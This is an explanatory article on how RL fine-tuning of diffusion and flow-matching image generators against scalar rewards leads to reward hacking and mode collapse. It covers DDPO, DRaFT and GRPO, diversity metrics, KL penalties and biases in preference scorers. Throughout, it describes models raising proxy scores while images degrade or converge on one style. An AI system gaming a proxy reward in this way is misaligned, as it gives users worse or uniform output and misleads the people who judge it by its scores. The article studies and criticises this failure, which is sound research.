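# Reward hacking and mode collapse when diffusion models are trained on scalar rewards

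## How diffusion models are trained against a reward

A diffusion model is a neural network that starts with random noise and gradually removes it to make an image. Flow-matching models work similarly but follow a smoother path from noise to image. Developers pretrain both kinds on very large collections of captioned pictures. A pretrained model can draw almost anything described in a prompt, but it often miscounts objects, misspells words on signs, or produces pictures that people do not much like. To correct this, developers commonly train the model further. A reward function gives each finished image a single number, called a scalar reward, and the training changes the model's weights to increase that number.

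Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises while the images get worse, and mode collapse occurs when the model comes to generate only a few kinds of image. Both can happen without a mistake in the code. Understanding their causes requires knowing what the training procedure adjusts and what it leaves unchanged.

### From noise to an image

Diffusion pretraining adds Gaussian noise to a real image in steps until nothing of the image remains, and trains a network to undo the steps. To generate an image for a prompt c, a sampler starts with pure noise x_T and applies the network repeatedly to produce x_{T−1}, x_{T−2} and so on, down to the finished image x_0. At each step, the network predicts the mean of the next, slightly cleaner image. The usual samplers draw that image from a Gaussian distribution centered on the prediction, which adds a little new randomness at every step.

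Flow matching adds no fresh randomness during generation. Each training example lies on a straight line between a clean image x_0 and a noise sample x_1, at the point x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t·x_1, and the network learns the velocity x_1 − x_0, the direction of the line. To generate an image, the model follows the learned velocity backwards from t = 1 to t = 0 by solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the same prompt and starting noise always produce the same image. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow matching model. It runs the default 40 steps for testing but only 10 during training, because reward training needs many images and each one is slow to generate.

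### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions so as to collect reward. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to image generation by treating denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of a series of choices. The pieces are these:

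- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image: (c, t, x_t).
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image x_{t−1}.
- The policy is the model itself, seen as the rule p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) for choosing that next image. The pretrained model from which training starts is the reference model.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is r(x_0, c), the score of the finished image.

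Reinforcement learning algorithms need the probability of the model's actions. The probability of a whole image is intractable because computing it would mean summing over every denoising path that could have produced the image, but each denoising step has a Gaussian density that can be computed exactly. An older method, reward-weighted regression, avoids computing these probabilities by retraining the model on its own samples, with extra weight on the high-scoring ones. Black and colleagues object that this method optimizes the reward only very approximately, because the ordinary denoising loss only bounds the likelihood of an image.

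The quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[ r(x_0, c) ],

the average score over prompts c and over the images x_0 that the model makes for them. This average contains nothing about variety. Suppose ten different pictures of a shop front would each score 0.90. A model that draws all ten in equal shares and a model that draws one of them forever have the same J. If one of the ten scores 0.91, the model that draws only that one is strictly the best. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly places the source of collapse in the expected-reward objective itself, and treats a penalty for leaving the reference model as a force that merely opposes it.

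### Three ways to raise the expected reward

The policy gradient is the most general of the three. The program makes an image, looks up its score, and changes the weights so that every step on the path to a high-scoring image becomes more probable:

∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · r(x_0, c) ].

The reward function can be a black box here because only its output enters the formula. In this form, the estimate is valid only for images generated with the current weights, so each batch allows only one update. To get several updates from a batch, Black and colleagues also use a version that multiplies each term by the ratio of the step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. The estimate gets worse as the two sets of weights drift apart, so they clip the ratio to a narrow range around 1.

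If the reward function is a differentiable neural network, a diffusion model can be trained by backpropagating through it. The chain rule carries the gradient from the score to the pixels, then back through the denoising steps to the model's weights. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists this method alongside policy gradients as an established way to train on rewards, and DRaFT is a well-known example. The gradient provides much more information about each image than a single score, because it shows how every pixel would have to change to raise that score. For the same reason, training should quickly find any pattern that the reward network overrates. The method cannot use a count of objects or misspelt letters as a reward, because such counts have no useful gradient. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for flow models, between differentiating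 through the ODE and approximating a policy gradient from probability estimates.

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of policy gradient that came over from language models. For each prompt the model makes a group of G images, and each image i receives a group-relative advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G).

The update uses each image's reward relative to its group's average instead of the raw reward. Images that score above the average become more probable, and those below it become less probable. Because the group supplies the average, no second network has to learn what score to expect for a given prompt. The update keeps the clipped ratio, and many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

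Dividing by the standard deviation can make tiny differences in reward count as much as large ones. Four images with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four images with rewards 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 get the same advantages, although the differences between them may be only error in the reward function. He and colleagues found that leaving out the division reduces reward hacking somewhat, but not enough to bring the scores outside training back to the level of the reference model.

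GRPO also assigns credit coarsely, because it gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) explains. Early steps determine the composition and late steps the fine detail, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) lists weighting them equally among the method's core problems. If an image with a good layout and a smeared background scores high, training reinforces the smearing along with the layout.

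### Why a flow model needs noise first

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why GRPO does not work on a flow model without modification. The clipped ratio requires the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation to obtain with a deterministic sampler. More importantly, reinforcement learning depends on exploration, and with a deterministic sampler the only randomness is in the starting noise.

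Their remedy is to replace the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which is an ODE with small random kicks:

dx_t = [ v_t(x_t) − (σ_t²/2) ∇log p_t(x_t) ] dt + σ_t dw.

Here v_t is the learned velocity, dw is the random kick and σ_t is its size. Kicks alone would make the images too noisy. The term with ∇log p_t compensates by pulling each noisy image towards more probable ones. For these models, ∇log p_t can be calculated from the velocity without an extra network. The noisy images at every time t then have the same distribution as under the original ODE, although individual paths differ. Each step becomes a draw from a Gaussian, as in an ordinary diffusion model, so the ratios are easy to compute.

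Liu and colleagues tested different amounts of noise on a text rendering task. The reward rose slowly at a low noise setting (0.1 on their scale) and faster as the setting increased to 0.7, but raising it further to 1.0 brought no benefit. Much stronger noise spoiled the images so badly that the reward fell to zero and training failed.

### Where the reward comes from

A model-based reward is the output of another neural network, trained on human ratings or choices. The aesthetics predictor that Black and colleagues used is a linear model trained on 176,000 human ratings. It is built on top of CLIP, a network that links pictures with text. PickScore was trained on people's choices between images made for the same prompt. ImageReward and the HPS series are other common examples.

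A rule-based reward applies a fixed check. GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours and positions, runs an object detector on the image and compares the result with the prompt. For counting, Liu and colleagues set the reward at 1 − |N_gen − N_ref|/N_ref, where N_gen is the number of objects in the image and N_ref is the number in the prompt. An image of three giraffes gets a reward of 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. For lettering, they used optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in the image and set the reward at max(1 − N_e/N_ref, 0), where N_e is the number of single-character edits between that text and the requested text, and N_ref is here the length of the requested text. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" also gets 0.75.

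Some rewards fall between these types. Black and colleagues scored how well an image fits its prompt by having a vision-language model describe the image and measuring how similar the description was to the prompt.

Each of these rewards is a proxy for what people want from an image. He and colleagues explain why both types are imperfect. A model-based reward is learned from a finite set of human judgements and is accurate only for images like those in its training data. Optimisation can quickly move the policy to other kinds of images, where a high score may be meaningless. A rule-based reward measures only one attribute of the image. For example, the counting reward stays at 1 even if the background dissolves, as long as the detector still finds four giraffes. Rule-based rewards are also less rule-like than they look, because the object detectors and text readers they use are usually trained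 networks that make errors.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe both types in the same way in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They hypothesise that any evaluator reduces a many-sided human judgement to one number, so very different outputs get the same score, and strong optimisation moves towards whichever of those outputs are easiest to produce. This seems closer to a description of the problem than to a testable theory, but it corrects the common impression that a programmatic check is safe from hacking because it is objective.

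### A definition of reward hacking

Let R be the true reward, meaning what people actually want from an image, and R̃ the proxy that training maximises. Write J(π, R) for the expected reward R of a policy π, and π_ref for the reference model. He and colleagues define R̃ as hackable with respect to π_ref when

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R) for some policy π that maximises J(π, R̃).

In words, some policy that is optimal for the proxy is worse, by the true standard, than the model from which training started.

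The definition comes from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. *GARDO* leaves this condition out. Without it, a reward of −R would count as hackable, although it was never a plausible stand-in for R. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. When the automated cars maximise it, they block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway speeds up while the cars on the ramps never arrive.

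A definition of reward hacking needs a threshold, since a proxy that leads to mediocre results has not obviously been hacked. The starting policy is a natural threshold because if optimisation produces something worse, the designer would have done better to leave the model alone. Laidlaw and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt to define proxies that cannot be hacked at all. Under that definition, only the true reward, up to scaling, would qualify.

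Nobody can compute R for images, so researchers check held-out rewards, which are scores not used in training. Liu and colleagues used four: an aesthetic score, ImageReward, UnifiedReward and the image-quality measure DeQA. If the proxy rises while these fall, hacking is the likely explanation. The test is weaker when the held-out score resembles the proxy. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, their image-quality measures did not drop even without a penalty, and they suspect that the measures overlap with PickScore.

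### Mode collapse, within a prompt and across prompts

A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, and mode collapse is the loss of whole clusters of acceptable outputs. Liu and colleagues count a decline in diversity as one form of reward hacking. But mode collapse is worth distinguishing from reward hacking, because the true reward in the formal definition scores one image at a time, and averaging those scores doesn't measure how similar the images are to each other.

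Given the prompt "a shop sign that says OPEN", a model being trained on the text reward might produce ten signs on ten different streets, all legible but grainy and smeared. This is reward hacking without mode collapse, because the reward has risen and quality has fallen but variety is intact. The model might instead produce ten photographs of the same blue neon sign on the same brick wall, each better than any the reference model could make. This is mode collapse without reward hacking in the formal sense, because each image is an improvement but the nine people in ten who wanted a different sign would not get one.

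The neon model has collapsed within a prompt, meaning that it draws nearly the same image each time it is given that prompt. Its images for different prompts may still differ. Asked ten times for a bakery sign that says BREAD, it might paint a wooden board in morning light every time. A model can also collapse across prompts. It could vary the building, lettering and camera angle freely for each prompt, yet draw everything, even bread and apples, in blue neon at night. A person who looks at ten images for one prompt might not notice this.

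### Measuring variety

The commonest measure works on features from DINO, a vision network that turns an image into a list of numbers that reflects its content. For a group of N images from one prompt, with features e_1, …, e_N, the diversity is the mean pairwise cosine distance,

Div = the mean, over all pairs i ≠ j, of 1 − cos(e_i, e_j).

He and colleagues compute this with DINOv3. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, use the older DINOv2, so the figures in the two papers are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues make ten images per prompt and add a second measure, the log geometric mean distance (LGMD):

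LGMD = the mean, over all pairs i < j, of log( ‖φ(x_i) − φ(x_j)‖ / √D ).

Here φ(x) is the image's representation in the compressed latent space where these generators work, and D is the number of dimensions of that space.

Cosine distance in DINO features captures differences in layout and content, but averaging it can hide duplicates. Five near-copies of one picture and five of another still have an average distance that is 56 per cent of the distance between the two pictures, because 25 of the 45 pairs contain one copy of each. LGMD catches this case because the logarithm of a tiny distance is a large negative number, so a few near-copies lower the mean sharply. However, LGMD also increases with changes that don't affect meaning. Shifting the neon sign a little to the left or covering the picture in random grain increases the latent distance, although a person would see the same sign.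 Reward hacking that adds noise could therefore be mistaken for diversity.

The sign of LGMD is not informative, although Li and colleagues read a positive value as healthy and a negative one as a signal of mode collapse. In their own table, FLUX.1-dev, the pretrained model in their experiments, scores between −0.031 and −0.056 before any reward training. Zero only means that two images have a root-mean-square difference of 1 per latent dimension, which depends on how the latent space happens to be scaled. Comparing LGMD between models is still informative. Both measures are computed on one prompt's group at a time, so they can entirely fail to detect a style that spreads across all prompts.

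### KL divergence in two directions

Mode collapse can also be put as a statement about two distributions, the one the policy has and the one it ought to have. The usual gauge of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) ).

The KL divergence, KL(p, q), is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. If p is the policy and q is the target, KL(p, q) is the reverse KL and KL(q, p) is the forward KL.

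Suppose the target has two modes: half the shop signs in daylight and half at night. The policy gradually stops drawing night scenes.

| Policy's share of night scenes | Reverse KL(policy, target) | Forward KL(target, policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 6.21 |

If night scenes make up half of the target, the reverse KL levels off at log 2, about 0.69, as the policy stops drawing them. This limit exists because the reverse KL averages only over what the policy draws. If night scenes made up a tenth of the target, the limit would be about 0.11. The forward KL averages over the target instead, so it grows without limit as the policy's share of night scenes goes to zero. Li and colleagues use this contrast to argue for a different training objective.

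The reverse KL penalizes images that the target excludes more severely than the forward KL does. If the policy begins to draw garbled signs that have almost no probability under the target, the reverse KL becomes very large, while the forward KL increases only because the policy now assigns less probability to good signs. This is why the reverse KL is usually called mode-seeking and the forward KL mode-covering.

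The labels can mislead because both divergences reach zero only when the policy equals the target. A policy that is flexible enough and trains for long enough therefore ends up matching the target, whichever direction it minimises. The direction matters when the policy cannot match the whole target or when training stops early. If the target gives almost no weight to night scenes, even a policy that matches it perfectly will rarely generate one.

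## Aesthetic scores without a penalty: collapse to a few images

The LAION aesthetics predictor scores an image from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. A picture of a toaster gets the same score whether the user asked for a toaster or a wolf. The reward r(x_0, c) therefore reduces to r(x_0). The highest-scoring image is the same for every prompt, so a policy that maximised this reward perfectly could return that image for every request.

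In 2023 two groups trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on this score with no explicit penalty for leaving the reference model. The model is now old, but the experiments show what happens when training maximises only a scalar reward. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) still counts the loss of diversity among the most serious drawbacks of reward hacking.

### Forty-five animals

Black and colleagues called their policy gradient method denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). For the aesthetic task, they used the names of 45 common animals as prompts. Training turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings, which is unsurprising because the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks. The score also rose for 38 animals not used in training and, to a lesser degree, for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs.

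Black and colleagues do not show how the aesthetic run ends. They chose not to study over-optimisation, and for their sample images they hand-picked the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate. Their two examples of over-optimised images come from other rewards. One model, rewarded for large file sizes, ended up producing high-frequency noise. Their closest evidence of when over-optimisation begins comes from a separate run on ImageReward with four prompts, which used the aesthetic score as the held-out reward. For "four wolves in the park", that score dropped within 25,000 reward queries (scored images).

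Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) did see the collapse in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. They trained the same model on the same 45 animals with their backpropagation method, DRaFT. The images first improved, then became very similar pictures with high scores. They say only that this happened "eventually", but the settings they list for small runs like this one are 2,000 updates with four images each, so the collapse took at most about 8,000 generated images.

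DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached 7.4 after 50,000 queries. The 7.4 comes from new results that the DDPO authors sent to Clark and colleagues, who report that the aesthetic results in the original DDPO paper came from a faulty implementation.

The DRaFT run collapsed despite some restraint in its training. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W_0 and trains a small correction BA, so that the layer uses W_0 + BA. Ordinary weight decay shrinks this correction and so pulls the model back towards the reference model.

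### What Clark and colleagues tried

They first tried adding dropout to the aesthetic predictor. Dropout switches off a random part of the network each time the predictor scores an image, which is meant to keep the policy from exploiting a fixed pattern in the predictor. The images still collapsed, even when dropout switched off 95 per cent of the units.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Over many updates, the policy maximises the predictor's average score across random dropout masks. That average is a fixed number for each image, so dropout replaces one scalar reward with another. If the predictor is linear, as Black and colleagues describe it, and dropout uses the standard rescaling, the average equals the original score, so dropout makes the gradient noisier without moving the optimum.

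The second attempt added a reward term that favoured differences between images in the same batch. Clark and colleagues measured the difference by Euclidean distance or by LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two images look to people. Neither measure gave satisfactory results. A large weight on LPIPS made the images in a batch more varied but lowered the aesthetic score and produced overly stylised pictures.

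This diversity term changes the optimum, because a policy that always draws the same image earns no bonus. But its design was weak. To save computation, the program paired the first image of the batch with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. Prompts were sampled evenly from 45 animals, so only about one pair in 45 shared a prompt. A model that drew the same image every time for each animal would still earn most of the bonus.

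Clark and colleagues then compared three ways to limit over-optimisation: stopping early, adding a KL penalty, and multiplying the LoRA correction by a constant below 1 after training. They found the last most effective and scaled the correction by 0.75 in their large showcase model. To compare the methods, they trained on HPSv2, a model of human preferences, rather than on the aesthetic score, and checked the results on PickScore. The comparison therefore tests for reward hacking but gives little information about variety. It is also a lenient test of hacking, because both scores are fine-tuned versions of the same network, OpenCLIP-H, and may miss the same flaws.

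Scaling yields a range of compromises from one trained model, while each strength of KL penalty needs its own training run. Jena and colleagues also interpret scaling as a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. If the training loss is bowl-shaped around the final weights, multiplying the correction by s gives the weights that would minimise the loss plus this penalty at strength α, where s = 1/(1 + α). A factor of 0.75 corresponds to α = 1/3. However, the bowl is an approximation near the trained weights, and the argument uses it all the way back to the pretrained ones.

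### Why nothing in the objective resists

Clark and colleagues read the collapse as a sign of "deficiencies in existing rewards". Jena and colleagues reply that it would happen with any reward, because it follows from maximising an expectation. The argument is short. For a fixed prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the policy draws image x. The expected reward is

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x),

which is linear in the probabilities. If r_max is the highest score of any image, then

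r_max − J(p) = Σ p(x) (r_max − r(x)).

No term on the right is negative, so J reaches r_max only when every image with a positive probability scores r_max. If only one image has the top score, the best policy always generates that image. Jena and colleagues prove this result for a policy that can be any distribution. They add that policies restricted by LoRA also collapse severely in practice.

The linear form also shows why the incentive to concentrate on high-reward images doesn't weaken as the policy collapses. Moving a small share ε of probability from image x to image y changes J by ε(r(y) − r(x)). This change is the same whether the policy already generates y 0.1% or 90% of the time. If the objective also rewarded variety, the gain would shrink as y became more common.

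The two groups are partly addressing different questions. Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" for what this report calls mode collapse, and their proof does not address whether the surviving image is any good. Better rewards can improve the image the policy collapses onto, but they cannot stop the collapse as long as they score one image at a time.

### Three images and a tie

Suppose the model can draw only three images for a prompt. Image A scores 6.0, while B and C each score 6.1. A policy that draws them equally often has an expected score of 6.067. Dropping A raises this to 6.1, a gain that could easily be smaller than the predictor's error. B alone, C alone and any mixture of the two all have the same expected score, so the point-mass argument rules out drawing A but not keeping both B and C.

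*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* claims that training destroys this mixture too. The paper studies the simplest possible learner, which has one adjustable number z_i per outcome and chooses outcome i with probability p_i = exp(z_i)/Σ exp(z_k). Under exact, continuous gradient ascent on the expected reward,

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. For the tied images B and C, the advantage a is the same, and the right-hand side becomes a(p_B − p_C). Whichever image is slightly ahead gets the larger update and pulls further ahead. The paper concludes that collapse is unavoidable even among equally good outcomes.

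The equation is correct, but the conclusion treats a as if it stayed constant. In the example, a = 0.1 × p_A, because B and C are above average only while the policy still draws A. As A disappears, so does the force that separates B from C. If all three images scored 6.1, the advantage would be zero from the start and no share would ever move. Solving the equations with B slightly ahead gives these shares, with time measured in units of how long A takes to fall to 1 per cent:

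| Time | A (6.0) | B (6.1) | C (6.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 35.0% | 31.7% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 58.4% | 40.6% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 68.0% | 31.9% |
| 70,000 | about 0.00001% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

Collapse among ties does happen in this model, but too slowly to be noticeable in a real training run. A larger problem is that the result depends on the learning rule. The paper's abstract states a different law, in which the log-ratio of two outcomes changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. That law describes natural gradient ascent, which measures step size by how much the distribution changes instead of how much the numbers z_i change. Under it, B and C would keep their original ratio and finish at 52.5 and 47.5 per cent. So the paper's claim that collapse does not depend on the optimisation algorithm fails for exact ties, although it holds for the loss of A.

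Real training differs from both idealisations, mostly in ways that favour collapse. Updates use finite batches, so a batch may happen to contain several copies of B, one A and no C. That batch reinforces B alone, and nothing in the objective later restores the balance. A diffusion model also shares its weights across all images, so an update that makes B more likely does the same for everything that resembles B. In a run of ordinary length, these effects seem more likely to remove tied images than the slow drift in the equation.

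The paper's experiments support the practical claim better than its theorem does. In one, a program moves across a grid towards two goals with equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. When trained with GRPO, the program reached both goals early on, but by the end of training it went to the first nearly every time, even with a bonus for randomness. The paper contains no image experiments, but if denoising works the same way, a model would come to produce mostly the kind of picture it can reach most easily, even when other kinds earn the same reward.

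Its remedy divides each reward by the share of the group that ended in the same outcome, which removes the advantage of being common. For the three images above, the shares would become proportional to the scores, at 33.0, 33.5 and 33.5 per cent. The method relies on counting repeated outcomes, but two generated images are almost never identical, so someone would first have to decide which images count as the same. The paper leaves continuous outcomes to future work.

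The aesthetic predictor gives continuous scores, so exact ties are rare. If image B scores 6.1001 and image C scores 6.1003, the optimum is to generate only C, even though no person could see a difference in aesthetic quality that small.

### Whether reward gradients make it worse

DRaFT collapses far sooner than DDPO, which suggests that direct access to the predictor's gradient makes hacking worse. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) roughly agrees, naming over-optimisation as a risk of differentiable rewards. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) instead calls both families of methods highly prone to over-optimisation, because both only maximise the reward. The linearity argument favours the second view, since DDPO and DRaFT have the same objective and therefore the same optimum.

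Their failures also look alike. When Clark and colleagues trained a model to produce images that are hard to compress, over-optimisation gave the images strong high-frequency texture and made them lose meaning. One octopus, for example, had more than eight arms. Training with DDPO on a similar reward had also ended in high-frequency noise.

The gradient is still suspect because it can lead a model to overrated patterns that the model would seldom draw by chance. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by rewarding a model for pictures that an image classifier would label as the wrong animal. When asked for a mouse and rewarded for "cat", the model drew animals that kept most of their mouse shape but had cat-like textures. Policy-gradient training might produce the same result, but more slowly.

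A fair comparison would take images from both methods at the same aesthetic score and check which set is worse or more uniform. The published comparison counts reward queries, so it shows only which method is faster. Speed matters in practice because, in a run of fixed length, a faster method goes further past the point where the images were best. But being faster does not show that a method loses more quality or variety for each unit of reward gained.

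Limiting where the gradient flows does not help much either. *ImageReFL* (2025) explains that most implementations save memory by passing the gradient only through late denoising steps, typically among the last 10 of 40. DRaFT was most compute-efficient when the gradient passed through only the final step. Such training can still change an image's composition as well as its fine detail, because every step uses the same weights and a change learned at the last step affects the rest. When Clark and colleagues used the trained weights only for the end of the 50-step process, they had to use them for at least the last 10 to 20 steps before the images changed substantially.

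### Which denoising steps lose the variety

Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse to the early, noisy steps, which determine the broad features of an image. They worked with a model of celebrity faces that takes no prompt and denoises in 40 steps. To find where in this process DDPO has its effect, they began each image with the DDPO-trained model and switched to the pretrained one partway through. Most of the difference made by training was fixed early, and even switching at the halfway point changed little.

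Hierarchical reward fine-tuning (HRF) addresses this collapse by leaving the early steps of generation out of training. It takes a finished image, adds noise back up to an intermediate step, generates several new versions from there, and applies the DDPO update only to the remaining steps. The broad features come from the original image, so training mostly varies the details. HRF uses fixed ranges of starting steps. A variant, HRF-D, searches for the starting step that gives the largest gain in reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting images.

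They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a sample, here from CLIP features of 2,142 faces:

| Model | Aesthetic score | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.11 | 10.34 |
| DDPO | 5.55 | 4.55 |
| HRF | 5.18 | 9.89 |
| HRF-D | 5.41 | 9.59 |

DDPO cut the effective number of distinct faces by more than half. Barceló and colleagues say that their methods achieve similar rewards while preserving diversity, but on the aesthetic task HRF made only 16 per cent of DDPO's gain, and a model that has changed so little will keep its variety. The result for HRF-D is more convincing, since it made 68 per cent of DDPO's gain with 13 per cent of its loss of diversity. Even so, DDPO must have passed through HRF-D's score of about 5.41 before reaching 5.55, and the paper does not report how varied DDPO's faces were at that point. If most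 of the collapse came near the end, stopping DDPO early would have worked about as well as HRF-D.

The switching test has a similar gap. It shows at which steps training changed the images, but these may not be the steps at which the images became alike. Jena and colleagues provide some independent support, since they also find that early steps determine which mode an image belongs to and later ones fill in detail. They conclude that any restraint should be strongest at the start. *Explore or Converge?* (2026), which shows hacked images from another set of simple animal prompts, instead attributes the problem to using the same reward at every step, which it says encourages shortcuts such as repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns.

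The linearity argument still holds alongside both explanations, because the optimum of the expected reward is the same whichever steps the training adjusts. HRF preserves variety by restricting what the policy can change, but training still pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring face.

That pressure destroys variety faster with some rewards than with others. When Barceló and colleagues used DDPO to make images easy to compress, variety as measured by the Vendi score rose from 10.34 to 13.04, while the average file size fell by more than two thirds. Many different faces can have small files, and at that stage of training the policy had not yet narrowed its output to a few of them.

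## Human preference scores: convergence on one style

Unlike the aesthetics predictor, HPS, PickScore and ImageReward score an image together with its prompt. A picture of a wolf should score badly for the prompt "a toaster", so a policy trained on one of these scores has to keep drawing different subjects for different prompts. It mostly does, but it comes to draw them all in the same style. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the usual outcome as a collapse to recurring styles, colours or visual templates that the reward model scores highly.

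### Learning a score from choices

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, built their scorer from CLIP, which has one encoder for text and one for images. Each encoder outputs a vector, and the two vectors point in similar directions when the image matches the text. The score of image x for prompt p is

s(p, x) = Enc_txt(p) · Enc_img(x) / τ,

where τ is a learned scale. Given two images for the same prompt, the model predicts that a person will choose the first with probability

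exp(s(p, x_1)) / ( exp(s(p, x_1)) + exp(s(p, x_2)) ).

Training adjusts the encoders until these probabilities fit people's choices. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the data determine an image's score only relative to the scores of other images that people compared.

Annotators ranked 107,515 groups of four images to create the training data for the scorer HPS v2. Each group yields six pairs, or 645,090 choices in all. The images came from four generators (CogView2, DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion) and a collection of photographs. On a separate test set, HPS v2 agreed with people's choices 83.3 per cent of the time, more often than two annotators agreed with each other (78.1 per cent).

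The test set also included images from five generators that were absent from the training data, but HPS v2 generally scored those five lower than the four it was trained on. The test therefore checks whether the scorer can recognise worse pictures. Reward training instead pushes the policy towards images that score higher than any the annotators ranked. No human choice constrains the score for those images, which is the problem He and colleagues warned about.

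In long training runs reported in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training reward and a held-out PickScore rose together at first, but the PickScore later stalled or fell. The model also began adding people to scenes when the prompt mentioned none, and drifted towards an anime style when the prompt did not ask for realism. More preference data may delay these problems, but developers do not rely on it. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a scorer on about 5 million votes covering more than 100 generators, and still adds a separate penalty for reward hacking.

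### How much the prompt counts

Wu and colleagues also ran the aesthetics predictor on their test set. Although it ignores the prompt, it matched people's choices 76.8 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for ImageReward. Many of the test pairs compare an image from a strong generator with one from a weak generator, and general appearance is enough to predict which of those people will prefer. A scorer trained on similar pairs can get most of them right by learning what people find attractive, while giving only modest weight to the prompt.

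Cleaning the prompts may have added to this. User-written prompts often contain long strings of contradictory style words, so Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove them. This made the annotators' task clearer, but it probably left fewer examples in which a person preferred a plain or ugly picture because the prompt described one.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for effects that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or missing detail. Each scorer then received the rewritten prompt and two images, one generated from the original caption and one from the rewritten version. A vision-language model, checked against human raters, decided which image fitted the rewritten prompt better. A CLIP model with no preference training agreed with that decision in 91.3 per cent of cases, HPSv2.1 in 56.5 per cent and HPSv3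 in only 38.1 per cent. PickScore, which is also trained on human preferences, agreed in 85.1 per cent, so preference training does not have to lower agreement as much as it did in the HPS models.

The same bias appears in models trained on these scores. Guo and colleagues compared FLUX.1-dev with a version trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP using DanceGRPO, a GRPO method for image generators. They asked both models for faces with particular emotions and scored how well each face matched the requested emotion from 0 to 1. After reward training, the match fell from 0.51 to 0.27 for angry faces and rose from 0.50 to 0.61 for happy faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) also finds that preference scorers give attractive faces higher scores whatever the caption. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising images for HPS or ImageReward made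 varied human subjects converge on White ones.

These results suggest treating a preference score as the sum of two parts, one for how well the image fits the prompt and one for general appeal. General appeal is scored by the same function for every prompt, so a policy can raise it for all of them by adopting one look. This explains how a reward that depends on the prompt can still produce collapse across prompts.

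### Structural faults that the scores miss

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on the same model. They used Janus-Pro, which builds an image from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text, instead of denoising it. Their results are therefore better evidence about the rewards than about diffusion training. They trained it on four rewards:

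- HPS alone.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and made the images less accurate in which objects they showed and where. Soon after 1,200 steps, the measurements collapsed. Training on the detector and ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. With all four rewards, the model also drew structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

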